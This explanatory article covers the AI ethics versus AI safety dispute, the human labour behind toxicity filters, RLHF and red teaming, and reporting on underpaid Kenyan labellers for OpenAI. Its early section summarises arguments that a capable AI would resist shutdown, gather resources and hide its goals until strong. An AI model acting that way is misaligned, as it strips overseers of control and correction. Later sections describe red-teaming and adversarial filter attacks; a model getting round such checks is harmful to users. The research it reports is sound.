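# Reports of traumatised data workers in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

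## AI ethics, AI safety and the quarrel between them before 2023

AI ethics and AI safety are fields that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics prioritise present harms, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, while people in AI safety prioritise the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. The two camps have argued for years over which harms deserve attention and money. Data workers became part of that argument in January 2023, when TIME reported that Kenyans earning under $2 an hour had read graphic text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer.

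Data workers label, rate, write or check the examples from which an AI system learns, and are usually employed by a contractor rather than the company whose name is on the product. In one version of the job, described by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the best-known figures in AI ethics, on the podcast Reimagining the Internet, people sit all day marking pieces of text as toxic or not toxic. Engineers then use those answers to build a filter that screens the model's output. Companies outsource this work largely because it needs many people for a short time and wages are lower abroad. A contractor can hire people for one project and let them go when it ends.

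### What each camp feared

Piper (2022) described the division in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published in Vox that August. The ethics teams worked mostly on privacy and bias, such as a system that refuses women the credit limits it would grant to equally qualified men. The other teams worked on "alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. They feared that training and oversight methods would become less effective as systems grew more powerful, until people had handed the future to machines whose goals they did not understand.

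AI ethics grew out of the social sciences and studies of algorithmic bias. Its researchers tend to see a harmful system as old prejudice and inequality in a new form. Gebru became known for a 2018 paper with Joy Buolamwini, which found that facial recognition systems performed worst on darker-skinned women. Other prominent figures were the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru's Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, and the scholars Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble.

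The safety camp's standard texts were Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and its most insistent early voice was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out their case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He starts from the premise that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, and that they may do so fairly soon. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may develop other goals and pursue them at human expense. Two ideas support that last step. According to the "orthogonality thesis", almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder. According to the "instrumental convergence thesis", almost any goal gives a capable system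 reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and, while it is still weak, to hide its goals. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this framework mathematically, but he thinks it has stood up well to criticism.

The main disagreement may be over how likely AI development is to produce agents nobody can control. Most people in the safety camp expected that continued progress would eventually produce them, while most people in the ethics camp thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace many of the camps' disputes over urgency, funding and good faith to this disagreement. They also find a difference in values. Safety research leans towards the greatest good of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research leans towards those who carry the heaviest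 burdens now. Someone could therefore take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still hold that the worst-off people alive today should come first.

### Who paid for the work

Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It began with global poverty, but many of its members moved towards longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The critical explainer by Globaia attributes the shift to arithmetic, since if most people who will ever exist live in the far future, helping them appears to do the most good. If a trillion people could live after us, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save. Critics distrust this kind of calculation because the population and the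 probability are both guesses.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the movement's largest donor, through the foundation Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor until FTX collapsed in November 2022. AI companies also paid for safety research. Scott Alexander observed in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers of more powerful AI.

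AI ethics also relied on industry money. Many of its leading experts worked at large technology companies because that was where the money was, Bender told a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). She thought this had done good in many ways but had left the field with poor incentives. Both camps drew salaries from the industry they worried about, and the ethics camp was the first to learn the risks of doing so. The familiar picture of rich safety researchers facing independent critics is therefore only partly right for these years.

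### Why two labels are too few

The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, which Häggström quotes, he said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He joked that he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

His first impression was partly right. Piper noted that the two kinds of researcher often worked on similar problems, and Häggström has taught AI ethics while writing mainly on safety. Members of the safety camp also disagreed with each other, and some thought that a safety researcher at a company racing to build stronger AI was making matters worse. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson divided his new colleagues into "Orthodox" and "Reform" wings. He described the Orthodox as expecting a few elite engineers to settle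 humanity's fate within a decade or two, which made everything else seem minor. Others have counted more camps. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) puts the number at three, and Häggström adds the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

Bristow and colleagues go further and call the binary false. They list questions on which people's answers don't divide by camp, such as whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether anyone can still steer the technology. That is a fair description of individuals, but the dislike between the camps was real, and people acted on it. In a passage that Genetic Literacy Project (2022) reprinted, Piper wrote that the camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other" and reported the ethicists' complaint that alignment researchers were ignoring real problems in favour of ones that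 might never come.

### Three meanings of "safety"

The word "safety" has made the quarrel worse, because people use it for at least three things.

One meaning of "safety" is inoffensive output. A chatbot is safe if it does not produce slurs, sexual content or gore, and the usual tool is a toxicity filter, a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect such material. Another meaning is protection from present harm, for users and anyone else a system affects. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* notes that "AI safety" once meant practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, before a new field adopted the phrase for alignment. In that field, "safety" has a third meaning, preventing catastrophe.

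A system can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. The credit model that disadvantages women produces no offensive language, so a toxicity filter would not flag it. A machine that hid its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, the scenario that worries Häggström, would have good reason to avoid offensive language. Filtering a model's language can even do harm if it removes what a minority writes about itself along with the abuse aimed at that minority.

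Both camps have a grievance about how the word "safety" is used. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving it for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it picks out. Safety researchers can object when critics hold them to account for content filters that have little to do with runaway AI. That objection applies directly to the case of the Kenyan workers, whose labels were used to keep output inoffensive. Blaming people who fear extinction for the workers' treatment requires evidence that the same people ordered the work, paid for it or depended on it. The accusation is not absurd, however, because OpenAI worked on both content filters and runaway AI and called both "safety".

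Data workers fit badly into these aims. Inoffensive output benefits readers, and preventing catastrophe benefits everyone. Protection from present harm could cover the people who build the filter, but in practice people took the phrase to mean protecting those affected by a finished product.

### *Stochastic Parrots* and the departures from Google

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the best-known statement of the ethics camp's case against large language models, has the same blind spot. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether such models had grown too big. A language model learns to predict text, such as the next word in a sentence. Google's BERT, released in 2018, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. By 2021 the largest model on the paper's list had 1.57 trillion.

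Their first objection was environmental. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the people who suffer most from a warming climate were not the ones who benefited from these models, since nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi for the Maldives or in Sudanese Arabic.

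"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticised the data used to train language models. It argued that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse, because the internet over-represents some people. GPT-2, for example, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The paper added that datasets had grown too large to document, so nobody could properly check their contents. It also warned that the rush for scale drew effort away from other research, and that readers would find meaning in text produced without any. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a language model that strings words together by probability, with no reference to what they mean.

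Two passages on filtering matter for the later dispute. Engineers had cleaned one widely used collection by dropping every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex. Bender and colleagues warned that this would also suppress online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. They were just as wary of toxicity classifiers, since one common tool gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups. They wrote that such classifiers would need culturally appropriate training data for each setting.

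Better filters of the kind the authors had in mind would need more people to read and label abusive text, in more languages and more countries. In their conclusion they list environmental damage, financial cost, lost research effort and harm to people who encounter or suffer from a model's output, but they do not list the work of labelling. They urged companies to budget for careful curation without discussing who would read the text or on what terms.

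Google's managers objected to the paper before it came out. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that, at a meeting in November 2020, a vice-president told her team to retract it. She wrote six pages in response to what feedback she could gather, and the vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. MIT Technology Review reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless the company met certain conditions. Gebru said that she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday and that Google had cut off her account before she got back.

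The charge of thin scholarship is hard to believe, since the draft had 128 references. A Google researcher in Montreal also said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for citation quality. By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the episode research censorship.

Google fired Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, on 19 February 2021. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that Google said it fired her for moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its network. Mitchell had been using software to search emails for signs that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Her firing is therefore less clearly about the paper, though it grew out of the same dispute. Gebru told Reimagining the Internet that a third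 Google researcher, Mark Diaz, contributed to the paper but left his name off because the company told him to.

Many in AI ethics concluded that technology companies would tolerate their work only until it affected a product. Gebru borrowed Mitchell's phrase "fig leaf" to describe the work that companies still allowed, and called for research funding that came from neither corporations nor the military. Bristow and colleagues also record resentment that some of the companies that had punished people for raising concerns about present harms later spent heavily on the safety camp's concerns.

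### Gebru's essay in WIRED

That resentment runs through *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), an essay published in WIRED on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. FTX had just collapsed, and reporters were scrutinising Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism. Gebru argued that they were overlooking the movement's more important role in driving the AI research agenda. She described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and wrote that its influence had resulted in a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

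Her argument is about money and who sets priorities. Data workers are not part of it, although she had written about exploited workers elsewhere that autumn. She also criticises companies for removing safety features as they competed with one another. She wants more safety in the everyday senses of the word, but rejects a movement's claim to own the term. Her complaint is in slight tension with the harm-shifting argument that critics would soon make, that safety techniques protect users by moving exposure to harmful content onto badly paid workers. A person can want both the filters and decent conditions for those who build them, but a company that adds more safety features will probably need more labelled examples.

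The hostility was somewhat uneven. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. This is one partisan's reading of the literature, and people with more money and better access have less need to ask for attention. The two camps had settled their opinions of each other before most of their members had heard of the Kenyan labellers, since TIME published its report seven weeks after Gebru's essay.

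## How toxicity filters, human feedback training and red teaming use human labour

Chatbots of the early 2020s depended on people who read and wrote harmful text. Some labelled passages as harmful or harmless so that engineers could train a filter, some ranked a model's answers from best to worst, and some tried to provoke the model into giving harmful answers. OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, published detailed accounts of this work in 2022. Methods have changed since then, but the papers are still a good guide to which tasks required people to look at unpleasant material, and why.

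### Toxicity filters

Developers of a filter must first decide what it should catch. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's filter, which had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three were also graded by severity. Sexual material, for instance, ranged from sex education, which the filter was supposed to let through, to erotica and then to sexual content involving minors. The filter gave each text eight scores, one for each main category and one each for the worst grade of sexual, hateful and violent material.

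People then had to read samples and assign them to categories, which is the kind of work the Kenyan labellers did. Borderline cases were hard to label. For example, quoting a racist remark in order to comment on it did not break the rule against hateful content. OpenAI's researchers held regular sessions with the labellers to settle such cases and checked samples from every category. They also used trained models to find labels that looked wrong. If more than 30% of the suspect labels they checked were wrong, labellers had to read the whole suspect batch again.

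After the labelling, engineers replaced the last layer of a GPT language model with eight small networks, one for each score. They then adjusted the model until its scores matched the labellers' judgements.

Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so a labeller reading at random would go through thousands of prompts to find one example. OpenAI therefore used "active learning", in which the current filter's scores help determine what people read next. In one experiment, OpenAI ran the filter on 500,000 messages and sent about 2,000 of them to labellers. Some were selected at random, and the rest were messages that the filter rated as probably harmful or classified with the least certainty. Labellers found something undesirable in 3.4% of messages when the selection was purely random, and in about 40% with active learning.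 In a batch of 2,000, this would increase the number of harmful texts from about 70 to about 800, and the number with sexual content involving minors from about five to nearly fifty.

Active learning made each hour of labelling more useful for training the filter, but also harder on the labeller, because it removed the harmless material between harmful examples. It does not necessarily increase the total amount of harmful text that people read, since a filter that needs a thousand examples of graphic violence requires someone to read a thousand with or without active learning.

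People had to read even the examples that a machine wrote. Public collections contained little text about self-harm or extreme violence, so the researchers had GPT-3 write some. One template asked for a forum post about cutting, written as a young teenager talking about a friend. People labelled the results, and the researchers used this early material to train the labellers as well as the filter. When the researchers added a large quantity of synthetic text with automatic labels, the filter got worse.

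OpenAI could use the finished filter to score what users type to a chatbot and what the model replies, so that the company can block either. It could also use the filter to find harmful passages in training data, which engineers would remove before a new model learned from them. Markov and colleagues mention a more distant use, making very capable AI systems reliable where a failure would be serious, for which they cite Redwood's work. This links content moderation to the safety camp's concerns, though in 2022 that use was still a hope, and the labels were not made for it.

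Markov and colleagues devote one paragraph to the labellers' welfare. They write that OpenAI found its labellers through outside vendors, which chose people for their skill and willingness to do difficult work. Counsellors vetted the labellers and told them about the risks before they opted in. The labellers had access to mental health resources through the vendors and could opt out at any time. The paragraph does not include the vendors' names or the labellers' pay, number or country, so a reader cannot check whether the vendors kept to these terms. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank the data workers for "handling sensitive content" and for helping to build systems that would reduce the human labour needed for moderation.

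### Human feedback training

A filter can only accept or reject a text. To change what a model writes, companies turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3, which simply continued a piece of text, to follow users' instructions, and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

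Labellers first wrote demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which also came from labellers. Engineers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.

Next came ranking. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller read between four and nine answers from the model and put them in order. Ranking four answers yields six pairs in which one answer beats another, and ranking nine yields 36. From these pairs the engineers trained a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers a labeller would choose:

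P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller prefers A, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, which had a 27% chance, the penalty is 1.31. Training reduces the average penalty over all the pairs, which makes the scores agree more closely with the labellers' rankings.

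The last step, optimisation, needed no labellers. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT so that its answers would score higher. A penalty limited how far it could move from the earlier version trained on the demonstrations. Engineers could then collect new rankings and repeat the process.

A labeller could therefore meet harmful text while writing demonstrations or ranking answers, but the amounts were modest. Labellers marked 0.9% of the demonstration prompts and 6.9% of the ranking prompts as sensitive. If the second figure held for the whole set, about 2,300 ranking prompts were sensitive, with at least 9,000 answers to read. Not all of this text was disturbing, because OpenAI's definition of "sensitive" in its hiring test included political and judgemental text as well as sexual and violent text. Offensive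 text was more concentrated in a separate toxicity test, where researchers deliberately included many offensive openings. Labellers rated how three models continued 1,729 openings, with and without an instruction to be respectful, for a total of more than 10,000 continuations.

OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to do the human feedback work for InstructGPT. It chose them partly for their ability to recognise offensive material. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. Those hired could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

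Nineteen of the labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, two were neutral, and all nineteen said they were glad to have done the task. The survey is good evidence that a small, carefully chosen team in direct contact with researchers can find this work agreeable, but weaker evidence about RLHF workers in general, because the client ran it, about half the team did not answer, and the published questions did not ask about distress.

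The reduction in offensive output was also modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no such advantage without the instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, and the main benefit of the labour was a more useful product. In a press article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, an independent research organisation, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of later models. She and others argued that companies deliberately played down how much they relied on it.

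InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team, which described RLHF as an important building block in several proposals for controlling superhuman systems. The same human rankings helped improve a commercial product, make its output more polite and support research on preventing catastrophe.

### Red teaming

Red teamers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output, so that engineers can fix faults that might not turn up during ranking. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowd workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models for the company.

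Each worker chose a topic, wrote a short plan and then chatted with an AI assistant, having been told to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Engineers used these choices to train a preference model for harmlessness, much as OpenAI had used its rankings. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and the worker ended each by rating the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers most often tried to elicit discriminatory remarks, hate speech, violent content, unethical advice or bullying, and less often content involving child abuse, self-harm or terrorism. Anthropic found that, of the kinds of model it tested, only those trained with RLHF became harder to provoke as they grew larger.

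About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. People could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage. The other 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

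Before starting, Anthropic's researchers interviewed professionals who had worked on the safety of content moderators. They then warned workers clearly about what they might see, told them to keep to topics they could tolerate, and suggested breaks, walks and cups of tea. They took more care over a follow-up task in which people read and rated 1,000 conversations that others had written. Because these reviewers had not chosen the topics, the researchers let them preview conversations and skip them, and shared a chat channel with them.

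The professionals had recommended paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of viewing harmful material. Anthropic did this for the reviewers, but the Mechanical Turk workers earned more by going faster. Some of them repeatedly asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for some group. Cost was probably not what prevented better pay. The researchers put the cost of the crowd at $60,000 or more and the full cost of the dataset, including engineers and computing, at ten times that or higher, so doubling the workers' pay would have added about a tenth to the total.

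Ganguli and colleagues also measured mood, which was unusual. They asked reviewers to rate how strongly the tasks had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". Reviewers added comments such as "These tasks are so fun". The figures are somewhat reassuring, but they come from 49 optional responses by 15 people describing how they felt about tasks they had just finished. A survey like this would miss symptoms that appeared weeks later, as well as anyone who had quit. The researchers write that the red teamers also enjoyed their task, but they give no comparable ratings for them.

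Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red teaming to content moderation. They argue that it carries an extra risk because a red teamer may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan what such a person would type and then assess how well it worked, whereas a moderator judges what strangers have posted. They warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code, and compare red teamers to undercover police officers who begin to lose their sense of self. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) similarly argues that red teamers create the distressing material together with the model, then have to document it and start again.

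The comparison is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, acknowledge that their essay is not an empirical study and that little research exists on the psychological effects of red teaming. They are more persuasive on who does the work, which includes salaried specialists, outside experts, more than 2,000 volunteers at a hacking conference in 2023 and, increasingly, contractors overseas. Salaried specialists have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a task, while volunteers can leave but have only the support that the organisers choose to provide.

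### Redwood's contractors and the injury filter

Commerce could explain why OpenAI, which sold access to its models, used labellers, but it does not explain why Redwood did. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) started from the worry that a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe through a single mistake. To practise making failures extremely rare, they needed a stand-in for catastrophe that ordinary people could recognise, and chose physical injury in fiction. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt, and a filter had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt.

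Redwood hired more than 100 labellers through Upwork, the data company Surge and a Facebook post. They read excerpts based on fan fiction and marked whether the last sentence introduced an injury. Anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise counted, including death. The published datasets contain about 390,000 excerpts in total, of which roughly 33,000 contained an injury. Twenty-five people supplied more than 95% of the labels, about 15,000 each.

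Contractors also wrote or edited violent excerpts, trying to make each one clearly contain an injury that the filter would miss. Engineers trained the filter on these examples and then had the contractors attack it again. Contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a gap in the original filter, or 13 with a tool that suggested words to change. With the retrained filter, they took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. By Redwood's measure this was a success, but it also meant that people had to spend longer thinking up injuries that the filter would miss.

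Most of this material was far milder than OpenAI's worst categories, so the work of Redwood's contractors was not equivalent to reading descriptions of child abuse all day. Some of the writing was recreational. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who described the two camps, organised a party to collect more examples.

The project shows that some research on catastrophic risk did use such labour. It also shows how little the researchers knew about the workers' terms. In a checklist attached to the paper, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they had no hourly pay figures because a third party had handled the contract. They entered "N/A" for risks to participants, which may only have meant that no ethics board had reviewed the work. Anthropic's paper from the same year has a long appendix on the subject, so a group with similar concerns could have looked into it.

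### What people still do

People were still reading harmful text for safety research in 2025 and 2026, though often alongside models that did part of the work. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful and described what each writer seemed to want. Adding the descriptions made the resulting safety classifier more accurate. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and machine labelling of hate speech on TikTok, with the stated aim of reducing people's exposure to it. The paper still recommends that people review what a classifier flags, because the classifier it tested tended to label criticism of immigration policy as hatred of immigrants.

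Language is another reason to keep people involved. The culturally appropriate training data that Bender and colleagues called for usually requires native speakers. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asia, hired 32 graduate students who spoke languages such as Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, each to review 100 samples per language.

Conditions in these academic projects look fairly good. The students who worked on *SEA-Guard* earned $18 an hour and could opt out. Annotators for *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of toxicity ratings, got at least $16 an hour, content warnings and a guide to mental health resources. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 samples a day and held daily 15-minute well-being sessions. But these were small projects whose researchers had to describe their methods in print. They show that decent terms are feasible, but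 are weak evidence of what commercial contractors offer.

Automation may also change the mix of work more than it reduces the harm. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), as machines take over routine labelling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive tasks, including hate speech, trauma-related material and adversarial testing. Active learning has a similar effect on a smaller scale, since it also leaves the hard cases to people. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully automate red teaming, and fear that the attempt will make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from their care. But a company that needs fewer readers can afford to treat each one better, so that outcome is not inevitable.

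The jobs differ in how much harmful text they involve and in what they are for:

| Technique | Human task | Likely exposure | Meaning of "safety" served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter | Read passages and assign them to categories | High. About 40% of samples were harmful under OpenAI's 2022 selection method, some of them extreme | Inoffensive output, with a hoped-for later use against catastrophe |
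| RLHF, demonstrations | Write good answers to prompts | Low. About 1% of prompts were sensitive | Mainly usefulness, then inoffensive output and research on preventing catastrophe |
| RLHF, ranking | Read and rank four to nine answers | Low to moderate. About 7% of prompts were sensitive, each with several answers | As for demonstrations |
| Red teaming, attacks | Invent harmful requests and pick the worse reply | High, but Anthropic's workers chose their own topics | Inoffensive output and protection from present harm |
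| Red teaming, review | Read and rate other people's attacks | High, on topics chosen by others, with an option to skip | Inoffensive output and protection from present harm |
| Redwood's injury filter | Label story excerpts and write violent ones | Moderate for labellers, with about one excerpt in twelve containing an injury. High but mostly mild for writers | Preventing catastrophe |

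## What reporters found about the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

OpenAI's paper on its filter did not name the contractors that supplied its labellers or give the labellers' pay. TIME reported some of these details on 18 January 2023 in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). The contractor in Kenya was Sama, a San Francisco company that labels data for firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

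Billy Perrigo, the TIME correspondent who wrote the article, had reported in February 2022 that Sama's moderators in Kenya viewed executions, rape and child abuse for Facebook, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. That story led him to the OpenAI article when he learned that OpenAI had also been a Sama client, as he explained in CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023). For the OpenAI article, he reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four people who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

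### The contracts and the pay

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. From November it sent tens of thousands of passages to Kenya, where about three dozen people labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ranged from around 100 to well over 1,000 words, and some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

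OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Most labellers were "agents", the junior grade. Three employees told Perrigo that an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170. Agents also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 by beating every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

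Sama gave TIME a higher range, from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top. The upper figure may be for team leaders, whom TIME's range does not seem to include. That would not explain the 14-cent difference between the lowest figures, and TIME's has better support because Perrigo had seen payslips. On either account, the lowest-paid labellers received less than an eighth of what OpenAI paid for their time. Sama replied that the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, analysts and team leaders. That is a reasonable point about any outsourcing fee, though TIME did not report how much Sama kept as profit.

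The contract sums are also hard to reconcile with people reading this material all day for months. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours. That is about 49 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 people, or ten weeks of full-time work. The contracts were supposed to last a year, and the work went on for four or five months. Perhaps the teams spent part of their time on other projects or grew gradually, or perhaps Sama billed OpenAI for fewer hours than people worked. How much each person read depends heavily on which explanation is right, and TIME's figures are not enough to tell.

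### Seventy passages or 250

Workers and companies disagreed most sharply about the daily routine. This is what each told TIME:

| Point in dispute | Workers | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 | Said it set no productivity targets |
| Average time per passage, without breaks | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes | No figure |
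| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four; group sessions only, according to two | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling |
| Leaving distressing work | No figure or rule reported | No statement reported | Had understood that workers could opt out without penalty |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker had about 2.2 minutes for each. An adult reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would read about 520 words in that time, with none left to choose a label, and so could not have read 250 passages of 1,000 words in a shift. At Sama's rate, the same reader could finish a 1,000-word passage in just over four minutes and have more than three minutes left to think about it.

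The length of the passages may explain part of the disagreement over quotas. Karen Hao, who covered AI for the Wall Street Journal, interviewed several of the workers in Nairobi. *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT*, a July 2023 podcast from the newspaper, reported that the first passages were no more than two sentences long and that later ones reached five or six paragraphs. A quota of 250 passages would have been feasible at the start, and one nearer 70 more realistic by the end. Neither the workers nor Sama told TIME when their figures applied. A lower quota would not have meant less exposure, since 70 passages of 1,000 words contain as much text as 250 passages of 280 words.

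Other testimony is closer to the workers' numbers than to Sama's. The Wall Street Journal reported that workers might read hundreds of passages a day. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on the project, later recalled in DING's *The Human Cost of AI* that he classified more than 700 texts a day, which would leave about 46 seconds per text in a nine-hour shift. His figure is not a good guide to an agent's workload, because checking another person's label is probably quicker than choosing one, and he may have been remembering the period of short texts.

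OpenAI's statement that it set no targets is compatible with all of these numbers. Sama ran the teams and paid commission partly for speed, so agents had a reason to hurry whatever OpenAI had asked for. But some texts were hard to label quickly. In early March 2022, a worker reached a long story in which a character is raped and later appears to take part willingly, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contained no reply.

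### What counselling there was

All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but they said pressure to produce more labels made sessions rare. One said Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for one-to-one counselling. Sama told TIME it was "incorrect" that employees could only attend group sessions.

Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he had attended sessions of 30 minutes to an hour, in which the counsellor asked about his day or his plans for the future. A Sama spokeswoman replied that the company's leaders had not known the project was affecting workers psychologically, and that the company also provided rooms for prayer and meditation.

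Accounts like Okinyi's make it fairly clear that there was some counselling. But in their later petition to Kenya's parliament, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, the former workers said they had received no psychosocial support at all during the contract. That goes beyond what Okinyi had told the Journal, unless the petitioners did not count a chat about future plans as support. The more modest complaint, that help was scarce and too shallow for the material, is much easier to believe.

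OpenAI's researchers stated as fact in their 2022 paper on the filter that their vendors provided counselling and let workers opt out. When TIME later asked about Sama, an OpenAI spokesperson called such terms "our previous understanding" and said that Sama had been responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI had evidently relied on its contractor's promises. Perrigo does not report that OpenAI made any checks while the work was going on.

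### The images and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a separate trial job for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. According to a billing document that TIME reviewed, Sama delivered 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Some were marked "C4", OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape or graphic death. OpenAI told TIME that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer, but did not say what these images were for. Perrigo thought the job was unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI was also developing image generators at the time.

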